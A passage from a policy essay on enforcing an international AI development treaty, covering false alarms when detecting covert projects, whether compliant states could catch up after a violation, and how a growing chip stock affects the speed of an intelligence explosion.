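Sabotage shortens the delay compared with a treaty because a government can act on suspicion, while an inspectorate would need enough evidence to persuade others. But acting on suspicion also means attacking some projects that turn out to be harmless.

False alarms would be common if cheating were rare. Suppose a rival is running a covert project in 50 cases out of 1,000. A suspicious signal, such as a missing shipment of chips, turns up in half of the guilty cases and in 5% of the innocent ones. That gives 25 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so a government that acted on the signal would be wrong about two times out of three. If it acted only after a second, independent signal of the same quality, it would be right 84% of the time.

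The older a covert project is, the more it gains from a delay in detection. If the second signal takes six months to arrive, a project at the end of its first year would multiply its software gain by 1.6 in that time, and one at the end of its fifth year would multiply it by 3.3. Early warning is therefore valuable partly because it gives a government time to check the first signal. A government that gets its first signal in the fifth year has to choose between acting on evidence that is probably wrong and letting the project more than triple its software gain.

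False alarms could also start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that rumors alone could make a state fear that its rival is fortifying data centers for a bid for dominance. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They want the powers to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. Covert sabotage makes this harder because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. This helps a saboteur hide, but it could also lead a state to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

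A country could also use an alarm as a pretext. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post about *Plan A*, points out that a country could use its power to destroy the other side's compute for reasons unrelated to AI takeoff. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by crippling everyone's compute.

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would prevent a president's hesitation from delaying the strikes. But a false alarm would destroy a large part of the world economy before anyone had checked it, and a violator able to fool the detectors might also be able to trigger them. The proposal makes sense only if false alarms are extremely rare, and nobody has built or tested such a detector.

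When evidence is weak, governments are safer choosing responses they can reverse. They could demand an inspection on the first signal, withhold the messages that keep the other side's chips running on the second, and reserve physical attacks for near-certainty. Fist and colleagues apply similar reasoning to domestic policy. If automated research crossed a risk threshold, they would consider moving its researchers and compute into safety work and new applications of existing AI. A false alarm would then slow progress somewhat, but the resources would still be useful.

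Better instruments are cheap by comparison. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware for *Plan A* would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

### Could the others overtake a discovered cheat?

Governments that discover a violation could also restart their own research and use their much larger stock of chips to catch up. In the worked model's main example, the compliant side has 100 times as much compute as the covert project and works four times as fast. If it made no progress during the agreement but starts with the same models the covert project started with, it catches up in about a third of the time the project had been running. A project found after two years loses its software lead eight months later, when both sides have about a 15-fold gain.

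This works only if the discovery comes early enough. A project found four years in, at a 100-fold gain, would reach a 1,000-fold gain about two months before the compliant side caught up. To reach that gain first, the compliant side has to restart within 3.9 years of the violation, about three-quarters of the breakout time.

But a state caught cheating would have no reason to keep its declared data centers out of the race. In *Plan A*'s projection for 2040, as Davidson gives it, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. If China had a two-year-old covert project and then put all its chips into the race, it would reach the 1,000-fold gain about four months before the United States. To win, the United States would have to discover the violation and restart within about ten months of the violation's start. If every other country joined the American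 side, the United States would have about 21 months.

Winning this way also means ending the agreement. The compliant side would be rushing through the intelligence explosion that the agreement was meant to prevent, against a rival with a head start. Davidson's "dry tinder" objection applies here. *Plan A* holds back new methods from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The chips are useful while the deal lasts, but if it collapsed, everyone would have far more compute for an explosion than if there had never been a deal.

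Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. A collapse in 2033 would then produce an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a collapse in 2040 would produce one about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Banned methods add to the danger because a violator would have read about them before the ban and could use them all almost at once.

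His figures are probably too high for the later years. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong raises the same objection as Trammell, that some steps take time however many chips a project has. The worked model's main example also gives a smaller effect. With λ at 0.3, 100 times the compute makes research only four times as fast and 10,000 times the compute makes it 16 times as fast, so a year's work would still take about three weeks in 2040. At that speed, a discovery that took a month to confirm would be nearly useless.

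How much the idle compute matters depends partly on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one. People who expect automated research to compound weakly therefore have the most reason to object to a growing stock of idle compute.

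The extra capacity could also make the deal less stable while it lasts. As more companies and countries gain enough chips for a fast explosion, each has more reason to fear that another will start one, and to go first. But the same chips keep a small covert project far behind the legal ones and would let compliant parties overtake it.

Davidson isn't sure which design is safer, but he leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved to be a mistake, governments could bring more chips online later. To switch the other way, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that their owners would want to keep.
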